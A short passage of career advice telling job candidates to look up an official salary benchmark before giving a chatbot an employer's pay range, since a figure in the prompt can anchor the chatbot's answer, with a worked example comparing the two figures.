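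A candidate who wants to use both an official benchmark and the employer's range should look up the benchmark before pasting the range into the chat, since a pay figure in the prompt can pull the chatbot's answer towards it. If the official median for the area is $140,000 and the employer's range ends at $120,000, the candidate can then ask whether the job is more junior than its title suggests or the employer pays less.
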